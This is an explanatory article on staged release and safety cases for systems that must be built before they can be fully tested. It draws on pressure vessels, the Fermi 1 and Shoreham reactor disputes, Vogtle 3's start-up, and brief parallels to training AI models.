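# Staged release of systems whose safety tests come after construction

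## Why some safety tests can only follow construction

Staged release is the practice of widening a system's use in steps, each conditional on evidence from the last. Regulators and developers use it when nobody can test a system at full scale until it exists. To run such a test, engineers have to fuel a nuclear reactor, fill the reservoir behind a dam, fly an airliner, or put a driverless car in traffic. The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model has to train it before finding out what it can do. In each case, someone must decide whether to build the system before the most informative test is possible, and decide later, with better evidence, how many people it may put at risk.

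Here, construction means making the system being tested, whether out of concrete or by training on data. A full-scale test is a test of the finished system at its real size, at its real power or under its real conditions of use.

### What earlier tests leave open

Engineers learn a great deal before construction by calculating loads, towing scale models through tanks, testing components on benches and simulating whole systems on computers. These methods sometimes fall short because of size. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section carrying that weight rises only fourfold, so the stress doubles. That effect is easy to calculate. Predictions are harder when several effects scale differently at once. A towing tank filled with ordinary water can reproduce a ship's waves at the right scale or the friction of water along its hull, but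 not both at once.

Parts also affect one another in ways that a bench test of each part will miss. Kelly, Bate and colleagues, in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, work through a computer system for controlling aircraft engines. A momentary error in its demand for fuel would probably do no harm, because the metal of the engine takes time to heat up, but a persistent one could overheat the engine. Even a momentary error could destroy the aircraft if, in flight, it deployed the thrust reverser, which directs an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. They cite the loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767. A bench test can show how often the computer errs, but the harm depends on what the computer is connected to and how long the error lasts. They add that engineers often have to rework such a system because it is hard to predict how much computing capacity it will need.

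A system's performance can also depend on its surroundings. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) covers systems that learn their behaviour from data. Engineers often train these systems on simulations because real examples of rare dangers are hard to collect, and performance can drop in real conditions. Training on real data does not remove the problem. A program for reading medical images may learn from one university hospital's patients and then make more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans, where conditions that were rare in the training data are common.

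Nobody can write a test for a failure that nobody has thought of. The National Academies use the term "open worlds" for settings in which a system will meet new kinds of object, vehicle or disease even within the conditions its designers planned for. A full-scale test helps only partly, because it lasts a limited time and covers a limited number of places. This is a reason to widen use gradually even after the test goes well.

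### A small example: the pressure vessel

A pressure vessel is a closed tank that holds gas or liquid well above atmospheric pressure. In the United States, the rules for making one come from the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The manufacturer calculates the wall thickness from the strength of the steel, and reviewers can check that calculation before anyone cuts metal. In the text that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes, the code has separate procedures for any part whose strength nobody can compute "with a satisfactory assurance of safety". *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), a study of the code prepared for the US pipeline regulator, notes that one of these procedures is a proof test.

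Once the vessel exists, the manufacturer fills it with water and pumps the pressure above anything the vessel should meet in service. Engineers Edge's *Hydrostatic Pressure Tests ASME Pressure Vessels* gives the minimum under the code's main rules for pressure vessels (Section VIII, Division 1):

test pressure = 1.3 × maximum allowable working pressure × (allowable stress at test temperature ÷ allowable stress at design temperature)

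A vessel that works at 10 bar and room temperature has a stress ratio of 1 and a test pressure of 13 bar. If the vessel will instead run hot enough to cut the steel's allowable stress to four fifths of its cold value, the ratio is 1.25, and the test pressure rises to 16.25 bar so that a cold test can represent hot service.

Water matters because of what happens if the vessel bursts. Gas under pressure behaves like a compressed spring, while water hardly compresses at all. The industry guide *Pneumatic pressure testing risks, and best practices* (2022) describes the difference in stored energy as substantial, and a rough calculation suggests how large it is. A cubic metre of water at 13 bar above atmospheric pressure stores about 400 joules through its compression. A cubic metre of air at the same pressure would release about 1.8 million joules as it expanded, more than four thousand times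 as much. (The stretched steel stores some energy too, the same amount in both cases.)

ASME's rules for boilers, a separate part of the code, go further and split the test into steps. In the version published by the Wisconsin Legislature, the tester gradually raises the pressure to at least one and a half times the working pressure, while keeping the general stress in every part below 90 percent of the level at which the metal would permanently deform. The tester does not have to look closely for leaks at that pressure, and may lower it to the working level for the close examination.

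The water test shows that one pressure vessel held a steady load once. Epcland's *Pressure Vessel Hydrostatic Test Procedure (ASME Section VIII)*, a commercial engineering guide, calls it "proof of design", which rather overstates the result. Corrosion, cracking and metal fatigue come after the test, and Lower and colleagues point out that the ASME code's rules no longer apply once the vessel enters service. Other standards cover inspection from then on.

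Pressure vessels are about the most favourable case. Testers can load a finished vessel beyond its working limit at very little risk, because they can use a harmless substance in place of a dangerous one. No harmless substance can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor, and a dam has to be tested with the same water that would flood the valley if it failed.

### Three gates and two questions

A gate is a point where someone needs permission to begin the next stage. Reactors, dams, aircraft, cars and AI models have quite different histories, but one can compare them at three gates: building, limited use and general use. At each gate, the questions are what the developer must claim about safety and who judges the claim.

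Before building a pressure vessel, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the claim that a tank of this design, made properly, will meet the code. It must first have satisfied ASME that its quality control system is adequate. The water test serves as the stage of limited use, and the claim there is only that the vessel is sound enough to pressurise with water while few people are nearby. Before general use, the manufacturer must claim that the vessel as built complies with the code, and an inspector must accept this claim before the vessel gets its stamp.

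Exposure, meaning the people, hours or settings that a failure could reach at a given stage, changes from gate to gate. The water test exposes a few technicians to a possible burst for an hour or so, while service exposes whoever works beside the tank over several decades. Planners may also put hold points inside a stage, where they stop to review results before going on. The return to working pressure in the boiler test serves a similar purpose.

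A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use, and someone is answerable for it. Certification is a formal finding by a recognised body that a product, or its maker, meets a named set of requirements. A licence is legal permission to do something, such as build or operate, usually with conditions. Certification does not itself grant a licence, just as approval of a car's design does not give anyone the right to drive it.

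Before building a system, a developer can at most make a provisional claim that the design can probably be made safe, and specify the evidence that will decide whether it is. A regulator who agrees makes a provisional finding, which permits building but not operation. Before general use, the developer makes a final claim about the system as it now stands, supported by test results. This claim is final only for the use and setting it names, and must be reassessed if either changes.

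### The safety case, and when to write it

In many industries the developer has to justify a safety claim in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes UK Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry and the railways followed after accidents of their own. Previously, developers claimed safety by following the regulator's detailed rules. Safety cases were meant to let the regulator set the goal and leave the developer, who knows the system best, to show how it has met it.

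Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, scope, argument and evidence. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, the scope states the conditions under which the case holds, and the argument connects the objectives to the evidence. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The scope covers who can use the model and how, and allows a margin for improvements that users may find after release. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

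Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) that the part developers most often neglect is the argument. He describes hundreds of pages of failure analysis with little explanation of how they bear on the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess at the reasoning. By his account, such a document is not a safety case, even if the company calls it one.

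If the safety case has to support decisions at several gates, the developer has to write several versions of it. Kelly takes three from a British defence standard for software. The preliminary safety case follows the definition of requirements. The interim case follows the initial design and some early checks, and the operational case comes just before service, with complete evidence. These versions do not correspond exactly to the three gates, and industries add others where they need them. Kelly and colleagues mention an extra case to clear an aircraft for flight trials, and that clearance is a gate for limited use. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, the operator had to present safety cases before first loading fuel, before first generating power and before sending any power to the national grid.

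Engineers can write a preliminary safety case before there is a detailed design to analyse, as they did for the engine controller. They start from an overall limit for engine failures that destroy the aircraft, about one in 100,000 flight hours, and allot the control system a tenth of that. They then list the kinds of failure that could use up this allowance and the evidence they expect to offer against each. For the timing of the controller's signals, the planned evidence includes simulation and trials with a real engine. Nobody has run those trials yet, but in the preliminary case the engineers commit to running them and tell the regulator beforehand which results would count as evidence.

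The UK Ministry of Defence allows factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information in a safety case. Before construction, a developer has to rely on history, analysis, judgment, and tests of parts and models. Only later versions of the safety case can include results from the finished system.

Developers used to write the whole safety case at the end, and Kelly describes the problems this caused. They had to defend the design they had, because they could no longer change it cheaply to strengthen the argument. They had forgotten why they made some of the choices that mattered for safety. At worst, they found that no satisfactory argument was possible and had to throw away a finished product. Kelly's main example is the Alpha Reduction Plant at the Sellafield nuclear site in England. Its designers twice produced a firm proposal before anyone considered the safety case, and both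 times serious problems forced them to redesign. They reached an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when the safety case had become one of the design requirements. This is one anecdote, and Kelly admits that few companies publicise such failures, but the mechanism is easy to believe. In this instance the faults were found while the plant was still on paper, when correcting them was expensive but possible.

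A safety case that grows with the system can still be a poor one. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that producing them can become a bureaucratic exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found. They also accept that industries have adopted safety cases because the idea looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

### Why training counts as construction

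Training gives an AI model its behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers using very large amounts of data. Buhl and colleagues count training as part of development, along with design, later fine-tuning and adding safeguards. Deployment begins when the developer releases the model to some users or uses it for real tasks. Under this division, the building gate for a model comes before the training run. Limited use often begins with internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model before release.

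A reviewer can compute from a drawing roughly what pressure a tank will stand, but no known calculation can predict what a model will be able to do from the data, computing power and method specified in its training plans. The National Academies point out that in machine learning generally, data take the place of a written specification, and the data are always incomplete. Existing methods of mathematical proof also do not scale to large models, so engineers have to rely on testing.

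Developers can estimate a language model's average error in predicting text before they train it, because that error tends to fall in a regular way as they add data and computing power. They have much more trouble inferring from that estimate which tasks the model will be able to do, including dangerous ones. To find out, they have to test the trained model or its checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Checkpoints let a developer stop training at a hold point, test the model so far and decide whether to go on, whereas the maker of a pressure tank cannot pressurise it until it is complete.

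Most published safety cases for AI concern the decision to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this amounts to calling a model safe because its developer tested it at the end and found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are one step among many. People dispute whether safety cases suit AI at all, but the objection about timing applies to any system that must be built before it can be tested. If the developer makes no claim about safety until the final test, nobody has judged whether the system was safe to build.

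## Fermi 1: a reactor built before it was shown to be safe

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of American electricity companies and equipment makers, asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for permission to build a nuclear power station at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The AEC both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power. PRDC named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and people now usually call it Fermi 1. The dispute over its permit went to the Supreme Court, which had to decide how much a regulator must know about the safety of running a reactor before it lets anyone build one.

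### An untried design near a large city

In most reactors, water or some other material slows down the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. PRDC wanted a fast reactor, which doesn't slow them down. It would also be a breeder, using spare neutrons to turn ordinary uranium around the core into plutonium, another fuel. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the reactor would produce about 1.2 times as much fuel as it consumed. Liquid sodium would carry the heat away. Sodium does this very well without high pressure, but it can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

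There was little experience to go on, and some of it was bad. In November 1955 the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho, EBR-I, partly melted its core. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, from an official history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's licensing work, describes what happened. The experimenters were raising the power while cutting the flow of coolant, and they knew that the fuel might melt. When they needed to stop, the operator misunderstood an order and used a slow shutdown mechanism instead of a fast one. The incident took about two seconds. Afterwards, people worried that under some conditions the reaction in EBR-I sped up as the core got hotter. Designers want the reaction to slow as the core heats, so that a reactor tends to stabilize itself. Later analysis attributed the surge to fuel rods that bowed in the heat.

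On 6 June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advised the AEC, wrote that it knew of no facts or calculations showing PRDC's reactor to be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But it said there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The advisers wanted proof that the chain reaction in its core could not speed up as it had in EBR-I, experiments on whether melted fuel could fall together and restart the reaction, and better evidence that the containment building would hold if that happened. They doubted that the answers would come before the planned start in 1959 or 1960 unless the AEC expanded its research, and even then they could not promise them.

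The advisers agreed on the letter but differed in how much confidence they had in the proposed experiments. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led their work on fast reactors, put his own confidence at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues as low as 50 percent. His main worry was that a technology this new was likely to produce problems its designers had not anticipated, while experiments could settle the questions people had already thought to ask. Many of these problems, he wrote, would be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. The way to find them was to build and run a prototype, which some of the advisers wanted at a remote site whatever the experiments showed.

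### A permit with a condition

The AEC's staff agreed that nobody could yet give the assurance the advisers wanted, but they expected the problems to be solved, and PRDC had by then agreed to carry out many of the recommended tests. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one before it was satisfied about safety. He said that waiting might delay an important programme and that he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good. Thomas Murray voted against the permit after the advisers' chairman told him that their view had not changed.

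This finding was almost entirely provisional. The permit allowed PRDC to build the reactor, but PRDC could operate it only if a final report showed "reasonable assurance" that it would not endanger the public.

The AEC did little to persuade outsiders that the matter was still open. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told a House subcommittee in June that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, while his agency was still considering the application. The AEC also refused to show the advisers' letter to the governor of Michigan and asked the congressional committee that oversaw it to keep the letter confidential. Meanwhile, an AEC official had given PRDC a copy. The AEC released the letter in October and admitted that its request to the committee had been a mistake.

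At the end of August, three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo, including the United Automobile Workers, asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. They also had political reasons, since they supported publicly owned power and disliked Strauss's reliance on private companies, but those reasons don't affect whether they were right about the law. The AEC granted the hearing but refused to suspend the permit, so PRDC kept building during the proceedings. The AEC heard witnesses in 1957, upheld the permit in December 1958 and confirmed its decision in May 1959.

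In 1957, members of Congress declined to authorise AEC research funds for the project while its safety was in doubt. According to the NRC history, Strauss protested that PRDC had already spent "very substantial sums" in reliance on the AEC's promise of help, and was entitled in justice to the research funds. He insisted that providing them would not prejudge the question of safety, but his argument from money already spent was close to the reasoning that the unions feared would decide the operating licence.

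### The legal question: sections 182 and 185

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set up a two-step licensing process. Under section 185, an applicant first gets a construction permit. When the plant is complete, the AEC "shall" license it to operate if the AEC finds that the plant will conform to the application, the Act and the AEC's rules, and if nobody shows good cause for refusing. Section 182 requires applications to operate to include enough information for the AEC to find that operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public".

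Neither section states what the AEC must find about safety before it issues a construction permit. But section 185 ends by providing that a construction permit counts as a licence for all other purposes of the Act, so the AEC may have had to make the section 182 finding before construction began.

The AEC had filled the gap with a rule, 10 CFR 50.35. The rule allowed the agency to issue a provisional permit with some technical information missing if it had enough to provide reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate at the site without undue risk, and was satisfied that the rest would follow. In their 1959 decision, the commissioners found such assurance "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit" and said they would demand more before allowing operation.

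### The appeals court says yes

The unions' first appeal succeeded. In the D.C. Circuit's *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960), two of three judges held that the AEC had to make the same finding before construction as before operation.

Judge Henry Edgerton relied heavily on a Senate debate from 1954. Senator Hubert Humphrey had proposed to forbid any construction permit until the AEC had completed the section 182 procedures. He argued that a company would otherwise invest heavily in a reactor and the AEC would come under considerable pressure to license it. Bourke Hickenlooper, the senator in charge of the bill, assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent and that the revised section 182 applied directly to permits. Humphrey then withdrew his amendment. Edgerton also cited the committee report on the bill, according to which section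 185 required the AEC to license any plant built in line with its permit. On that reading, the AEC would have no later chance to refuse, so Congress must have meant the AEC to settle safety before it issued the permit.

Edgerton then held that the AEC had not settled whether the plant could run without a credible chance of releasing radioactive material. The commissioners had expressed confidence that research would settle this before the plant was finished, which to Edgerton implied that the existing evidence did not. He thought the possible harm so great that any doubt about the Act should be resolved in favor of safety. According to an NRC chronology, a 1957 AEC study had estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor would kill 3,000 people and cause $7 billion in damage, although the experts agreed that such an accident was extremely unlikely. About two million people lived within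 30 miles of Lagoona Beach. Edgerton concluded that Congress could not have meant to allow a reactor so close to so many people without compelling reasons, and that the AEC had given none.

Edgerton also shared Humphrey's worry about money. PRDC had estimated its costs at about $44 million. He wrote that once it had spent that much, the pressure to let the reactor operate without adequate assurance "may be irresistible".

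### The Supreme Court says no

A year later the U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision by seven votes to two, and the permit stood. Justice William Brennan read section 185 as requiring a fresh decision on operation after the permit was issued and the plant was built. To receive an operating licence, a completed plant must meet further conditions, including a finding that it will comply with the Act and its requirement to protect the public. Because a permit could not guarantee a licence, the AEC did not need to finish its safety review before issuing the permit.

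The wording of the AEC's rule supported him. The first finding it requires is by definition based on incomplete information and concerns only a general type of reactor, while the second concerns the final design. Brennan thought this difference was justified because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve a problem "in the very process of construction itself".

Brennan read the Senate debate as an exchange about hearings and notice, and he called the committee's statement inadvertent. He had fairly good evidence from 1954, when industry witnesses complained to Congress that under the bill a company might build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. Congress left the bill as it was. The AEC had also used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and the congressional committee knew this and never suggested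 changing it. Brennan found nothing in the Act that required compelling reasons to build near a city.

The ruling did not decide whether Fermi 1 was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's side, had told a senator beforehand that it would not. Cox thought Congress had been right to leave disputed safety questions to the AEC, even though this allowed the AEC to make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

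### The momentum argument

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He agreed with the appeals court that the Act required a finding on safety before construction, and pointed out that the AEC itself had said the safety of such a reactor was not "positively established". He objected to the two-step scheme because, once a company has spent millions on a finished plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He argued that this happens both because people want to save the investment and because no agency wants to have been the architect of a "white elephant". He called the majority's interpretation a "light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process.

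Brennan answered that the builder carries the financial risk. PRDC had known from the start that it might never get a licence and could lose everything it had spent. The law forbade the AEC to consider PRDC's investment when it judged safety, as the government and PRDC both conceded. Before the reactor could operate, the safety advisers would have to report publicly and the AEC would have to hold hearings, after which the unions could go back to court. Even with a licence, the reactor would reach full power only in steps, each with its own hearing.

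This settles who loses the money if the AEC refuses a licence, but it only partly answers Douglas's point, which was about the judgment of the people deciding. A company that will bear the whole loss has more reason to fight for a licence, and officials who approved a project have their reputations tied to it, whoever paid for it. The procedural safeguards are the stronger part of Brennan's answer because they bring in people who had no part in the original decision.

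Judge Warren Burger, who dissented in the appeals court, had gone further than Brennan. He could not believe that commissioners under oath would approve a dangerous reactor to save an investment of $40 or $50 million. He wrote that PRDC's backers knew they were making a scientific gamble and might well end up with an expensive plant they could not use. But he conceded that in "a developed and mature industry", a large investment in machinery might conceivably have a subtle influence on the decision to license it. Nuclear power was not yet a mature industry in 1960, but it later became one.

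### What happened at the plant

For a few years, events supported the majority's position. In their *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), the safety advisers withdrew the reservations they had expressed in 1955 and 1956. They cited operating experience from British and Soviet fast reactors and from EBR-I with two new cores, as well as progress in understanding temperature effects, core distortion and containment. They did not cite any operating experience from EBR-II, the larger AEC breeder whose results Brooks had wanted to see first.

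They were still cautious about the next stage, supporting operation only up to 1 megawatt of heat, against a planned 200. They noted that some equipment needed at high power was unnecessary at that level. Nothing in their letter suggests that the money already spent had influenced them. They had received the evidence they asked for over six years. The reactor sustained its first chain reaction in August 1963 and stayed at very low power for more than two years before the AEC let PRDC go higher.

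On 5 October 1966, operators raising the reactor's power noticed abnormal readings, and then radiation alarms sounded in the containment building. They shut the reactor down. Fuel in two assemblies had partly melted, but no dangerous amount of radioactive material escaped from the plant. After a long search, investigators found that a piece of zirconium plate had come loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. By most accounts, the builders had added these plates late in the project to protect the bottom of the vessel if fuel melted.

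This was the kind of surprise Brooks had described. The advisers' questions in 1956 were about the physics of the core and what would follow a meltdown, but the cause was a loose piece of metal. A prototype at a more remote site might have revealed the fault, but only if it had the same plates. The slow increase in power helped, because the reactor was well below its licensed limit when the fuel melted and so had less heat to remove. The accident is weaker evidence for Douglas. Nobody had identified the fault, so a regulator with no investment to think about could easily have approved the same design.

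PRDC restarted the reactor in 1970, nearly four years after the accident. It reached 200 megawatts that October but ran little after that. By 1972 the fuel was close to the end of its permitted life and PRDC had not secured the money for a new core, so it decided to close the plant.

### Shoreham: a finished plant that never opened

The Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, New York, was a harder test of the momentum argument. The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on it. Shoreham was a water-cooled reactor of an established type, and by the 1980s the industry was mature enough for Burger's concession to apply.

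After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC required an emergency plan for the area around each plant. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that no plan could get people away from Shoreham safely, and the state government sided with the county. The NRC's rules still allowed a plant to run at up to 5 percent of full power without an approved plan for the surrounding area, since a reactor at low power builds up far less radioactive material. The NRC licensed Shoreham for low-power tests in 1985. In 1987 it changed its rules so that a company could rely on its own emergency plan if the local authorities refused to take part, and in April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full-power licence. By then the company had agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar, and Shoreham never ran commercially.

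This disproves the strong version of the momentum argument, that a finished plant always opens. A weaker version fits the case fairly well. The federal regulator, the NRC, licensed the plant after changing a rule that stood in the way. That does not prove the investment influenced the NRC, which may simply have judged the risk acceptable. But the refusal came from a county and a state that had not issued the construction permit and did not have to defend it. Brennan's answer about financial risk did not hold up well at Shoreham, because the settlement let the company recover much of its spending from its customers, who had never agreed to take the risk.

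The low-power tests were equivalent to only about two days at full power, but they also left the plant contaminated. Neutrons from the chain reaction had made the steel in and around the core radioactive, and the fuel now contained radioactive waste products. Before the tests, the state's power authority could have treated most of the site like any other unwanted power station. Now it had to dismantle a radioactive plant and pay another company to take the slightly used fuel.

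The county and the state had objected to the tests for this reason. Low-power testing was cautious in that the neighbours' exposure was small at 5 percent power, but it was irreversible and worth doing only if the plant had a fair prospect of opening. The NRC could have resolved the evacuation dispute first, because it did not depend on how the reactor behaved at low power.

### What a builder may still leave open

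Companies can still use the two-step licence. In 1989 the NRC added the option of a combined licence to build and operate, so that it could resolve more questions early. In 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* describes one change that would let developers start work on parts of a plant that do not matter for safety as soon as the NRC had formally accepted their application for review. This would not weaken the test for a construction permit, but developers could spend more money before the NRC applied it.

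The test remains in 10 CFR 50.35, in more demanding terms than in 1956. In the text FindLaw publishes, the NRC may issue a construction permit to an applicant who has not supplied all the technical information if it makes certain findings. The applicant must have described the proposed design and identified the main features that protect the public. Any missing information must be of a kind "which can reasonably be left for later consideration", and the applicant must supply it in the final safety report. Where a safety feature still needs research, the applicant must describe the feature and set out a programme reasonably designed to resolve the questions about it. The NRC must then find reasonable assurance that those questions will be resolved by the latest date given for completing construction, and that the plant can operate at the site without undue risk. The permit does not approve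 the safety of any particular design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and the NRC includes it in the permit.

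## Reactor start-up in steps: Vogtle 3 and the test reactors of 2026

The companies behind Fermi 1 and Shoreham needed one permission to build and another to operate. Under a combined licence, a company gets both before it starts construction, but the finished plant must pass a list of checks before it can operate. Vogtle 3, a large water-cooled reactor in Georgia, and its twin Vogtle 4 were the first plants to go through the whole process. In June and July 2026, four small reactors sustained their first chain reactions under a different authority, the US Department of Energy (DOE), which had a presidential deadline to meet. The two routes differ in how much a developer must settle before building and in who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

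### A licence with a list attached

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, an applicant for a combined licence must supply essentially the same information as an applicant for an operating licence. It therefore has to finish most of the design before applying. It can save work by choosing a design the NRC has already certified, because nobody can then reopen the questions the certification settled. Vogtle's owners chose Westinghouse's AP1000 and got their licence in February 2012.

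The licence contains a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each entry names a design feature, the check the company must carry out on it, and the result that counts as a pass. The NRC must find that the plant meets every criterion before the company may load fuel. The NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)* explains that the list must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the plant complies with its licence, the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's rules.

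The word "sufficient" matters most to people who object to the plant. When the plant is nearly ready, neighbours can ask for a hearing, but they must make a plausible case that it fails to meet a particular criterion and that this would affect safety. They can't use the hearing to argue that the list of criteria is incomplete. Justice Brennan had defended the two-step licence because it required a fresh decision on safety once the plant was built, and the combined licence removes much of that decision.

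In exchange, the regulator commits itself before the company spends most of the money. An official who feels pressure to approve a finished plant has a written criterion to apply and less room to be lenient. The list also covers emergency planning, so a dispute like Shoreham's ought to come up before construction. The protection is incomplete because a company can ask the NRC to amend the licence during construction. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, a template in which staff explain their final finding, has blanks for the number of criteria in the licence at first and at the end.

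### How a company closes a criterion

One of the AP1000's criteria closely resembles the water test of a pressure vessel. The design commitment is that certain parts of the reactor's cooling system, built to ASME's nuclear code, will hold their design pressure. The check is a hydrostatic test of every part for which the code requires one. The plant meets the criterion when a report concludes that the results conform to the code.

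The licence holder, Southern Nuclear, had to ensure that the tests took place, keep the records and send the NRC a closure notice. NRC staff read every such notice and compare it with the wording of the licence. Under the NRC template, the notice must summarise the method and the reasons for concluding that the plant passed, so a bare statement that the company did the test is not enough. Staff reject inadequate notices, and the company has to submit new ones. The staff who read a notice do not check for themselves that the test happened as described. Inspectors do this for a selected sample of the criteria, and compare some notices with the company's records. For a criterion outside the sample, the NRC relies on the company's signed account and on its general inspection of how the company controls quality.

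A closed criterion can reopen if the company finds a material error in its notice or makes an engineering change that undermines the original result. The company must then tell the NRC and show that the plant still meets the criterion.

Sampling did catch problems. In 2021 a special NRC inspection faulted Southern Nuclear over safety-related cables at Vogtle 3 that builders had not kept properly separate from others. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, write that some criteria on the list were too restrictive, some used poorly defined terms and others did not make clear how to carry out the check. Whenever the construction schedule changed, inspectors also wasted time chasing items they had picked in advance. By the time of the final finding they had spent 29 percent more than the 15,000 hours planned for direct inspection of Vogtle 3's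 list, but 32 percent less than planned on Vogtle 4's. Much of the difference was probably because inspectors were doing the work for the first time at Vogtle 3.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC protected the public without delaying construction unnecessarily. They directed NRC offices responsible for that oversight, so they are partly judging their own work. The delay was about a week, measured from Southern Nuclear's notice that everything was complete to the NRC's finding.

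### Vogtle 3 from fuel to full power

Southern Nuclear had run its largest tests without fuel, the hot functional tests, in 2021. In these tests, the coolant pumps churn the water, which heats it until the plant reaches operating temperature and pressure. On 3 August 2022 the NRC found that Vogtle 3 met all its acceptance criteria. The criteria then stopped being requirements, and the operating limits in the licence took effect.

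Since the company had to meet every criterion before it loaded fuel, none of the criteria could depend on a chain reaction. The full-scale test came afterwards, under separate licence conditions that divide start-up into fuel loading, operation at up to 5 percent of full power, and operation at up to 100 percent. Before moving to the next stage, the company reviews the results against the design predictions and, if satisfied, notifies the NRC in writing. It can then proceed without a new finding by the NRC, though the agency has inspectors at the site and can intervene.

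Southern Nuclear loaded the 157 fuel assemblies in October 2022. At this stage, operators monitor the neutrons as fuel goes in, then check that the control rods drop into the core fast enough and that the pumps push enough water through it. Reaching criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, took longer than the company had planned. Some piping in the cooling system vibrated too much and needed more support, a valve dripped, and there was a problem with the flow through the coolant pumps. The reactor went critical on 6 March 2023.

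Below 5 percent power, operators measure how strongly the control rods slow the reaction and how the reaction responds as the water warms. The reaction should weaken with warming, a property that people had doubted in EBR-I. The operators then raise the power to a series of plateaus, with the main ones at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent under NRC guidance for water-cooled reactors. At each plateau they map how power is distributed across the core, adjust the neutron detectors to match the plant's heat output, and measure radiation outside the shielding. They also disturb the plant on purpose at suitable power levels, for instance by suddenly cutting its electrical load, to see whether the controls return it to a steady state.

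At each plateau, staff hold the power steady and review the results before raising it again. If the neutron detectors read a tenth too low, operators would see 22.5 percent at a true power of 25 percent and have a wide margin in which to find the error. If they found it only near full power, they could already have taken the reactor past its limit.

Vogtle 3 first supplied electricity to the grid at the end of March and reached full power on 29 May. In June the company found a degraded seal in the main generator, which holds in the hydrogen used for cooling, and postponed commercial operation. Commercial operation began on 31 July 2023, almost a year after the NRC's finding.

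Four AP1000s were already running in China when Southern Nuclear loaded fuel into Vogtle 3, so the design had been tried. The faults the company reported were in pipe supports, a valve, pump flow and a seal. Certifying the design could not have ruled these out, because they depend on how a particular plant is built. Staged start-up let the company find them before the plant reached full power or soon after.

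### Britain asks for a new safety report at each stage

The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), keeps more of the decisions. Some of the standard conditions in its site licence let it forbid the developer to begin a stage of construction or commissioning without its consent. The developer writes a pre-construction safety report, a pre-commissioning report before it starts testing the plant's systems, and a pre-operational report before normal operation. Each report adds what the developer has learned since the previous one, as the successive safety cases at Sizewell B did.

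ONR accepted the general design for Hinkley Point C, a two-reactor station in Somerset, in December 2012. The developer still needed ONR's consent to pour the first concrete for the buildings around the first reactor, and received it in November 2018.

A British developer therefore can't know at the outset exactly what evidence will satisfy the regulator ten years later. An American developer mostly can, and the NRC created the combined licence partly to provide that predictability. The British arrangement makes it easier for the regulator to ask new questions when construction or testing raises them, but it also lets the regulator keep asking while the developer pays interest on a half-built plant.

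### Four reactors in a month

The NRC licenses commercial reactors, but DOE and the Pentagon can authorise noncommercial ones (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). In May 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to get at least three advanced reactors critical by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. DOE set up a Reactor Pilot Program to approve them under its own authority.

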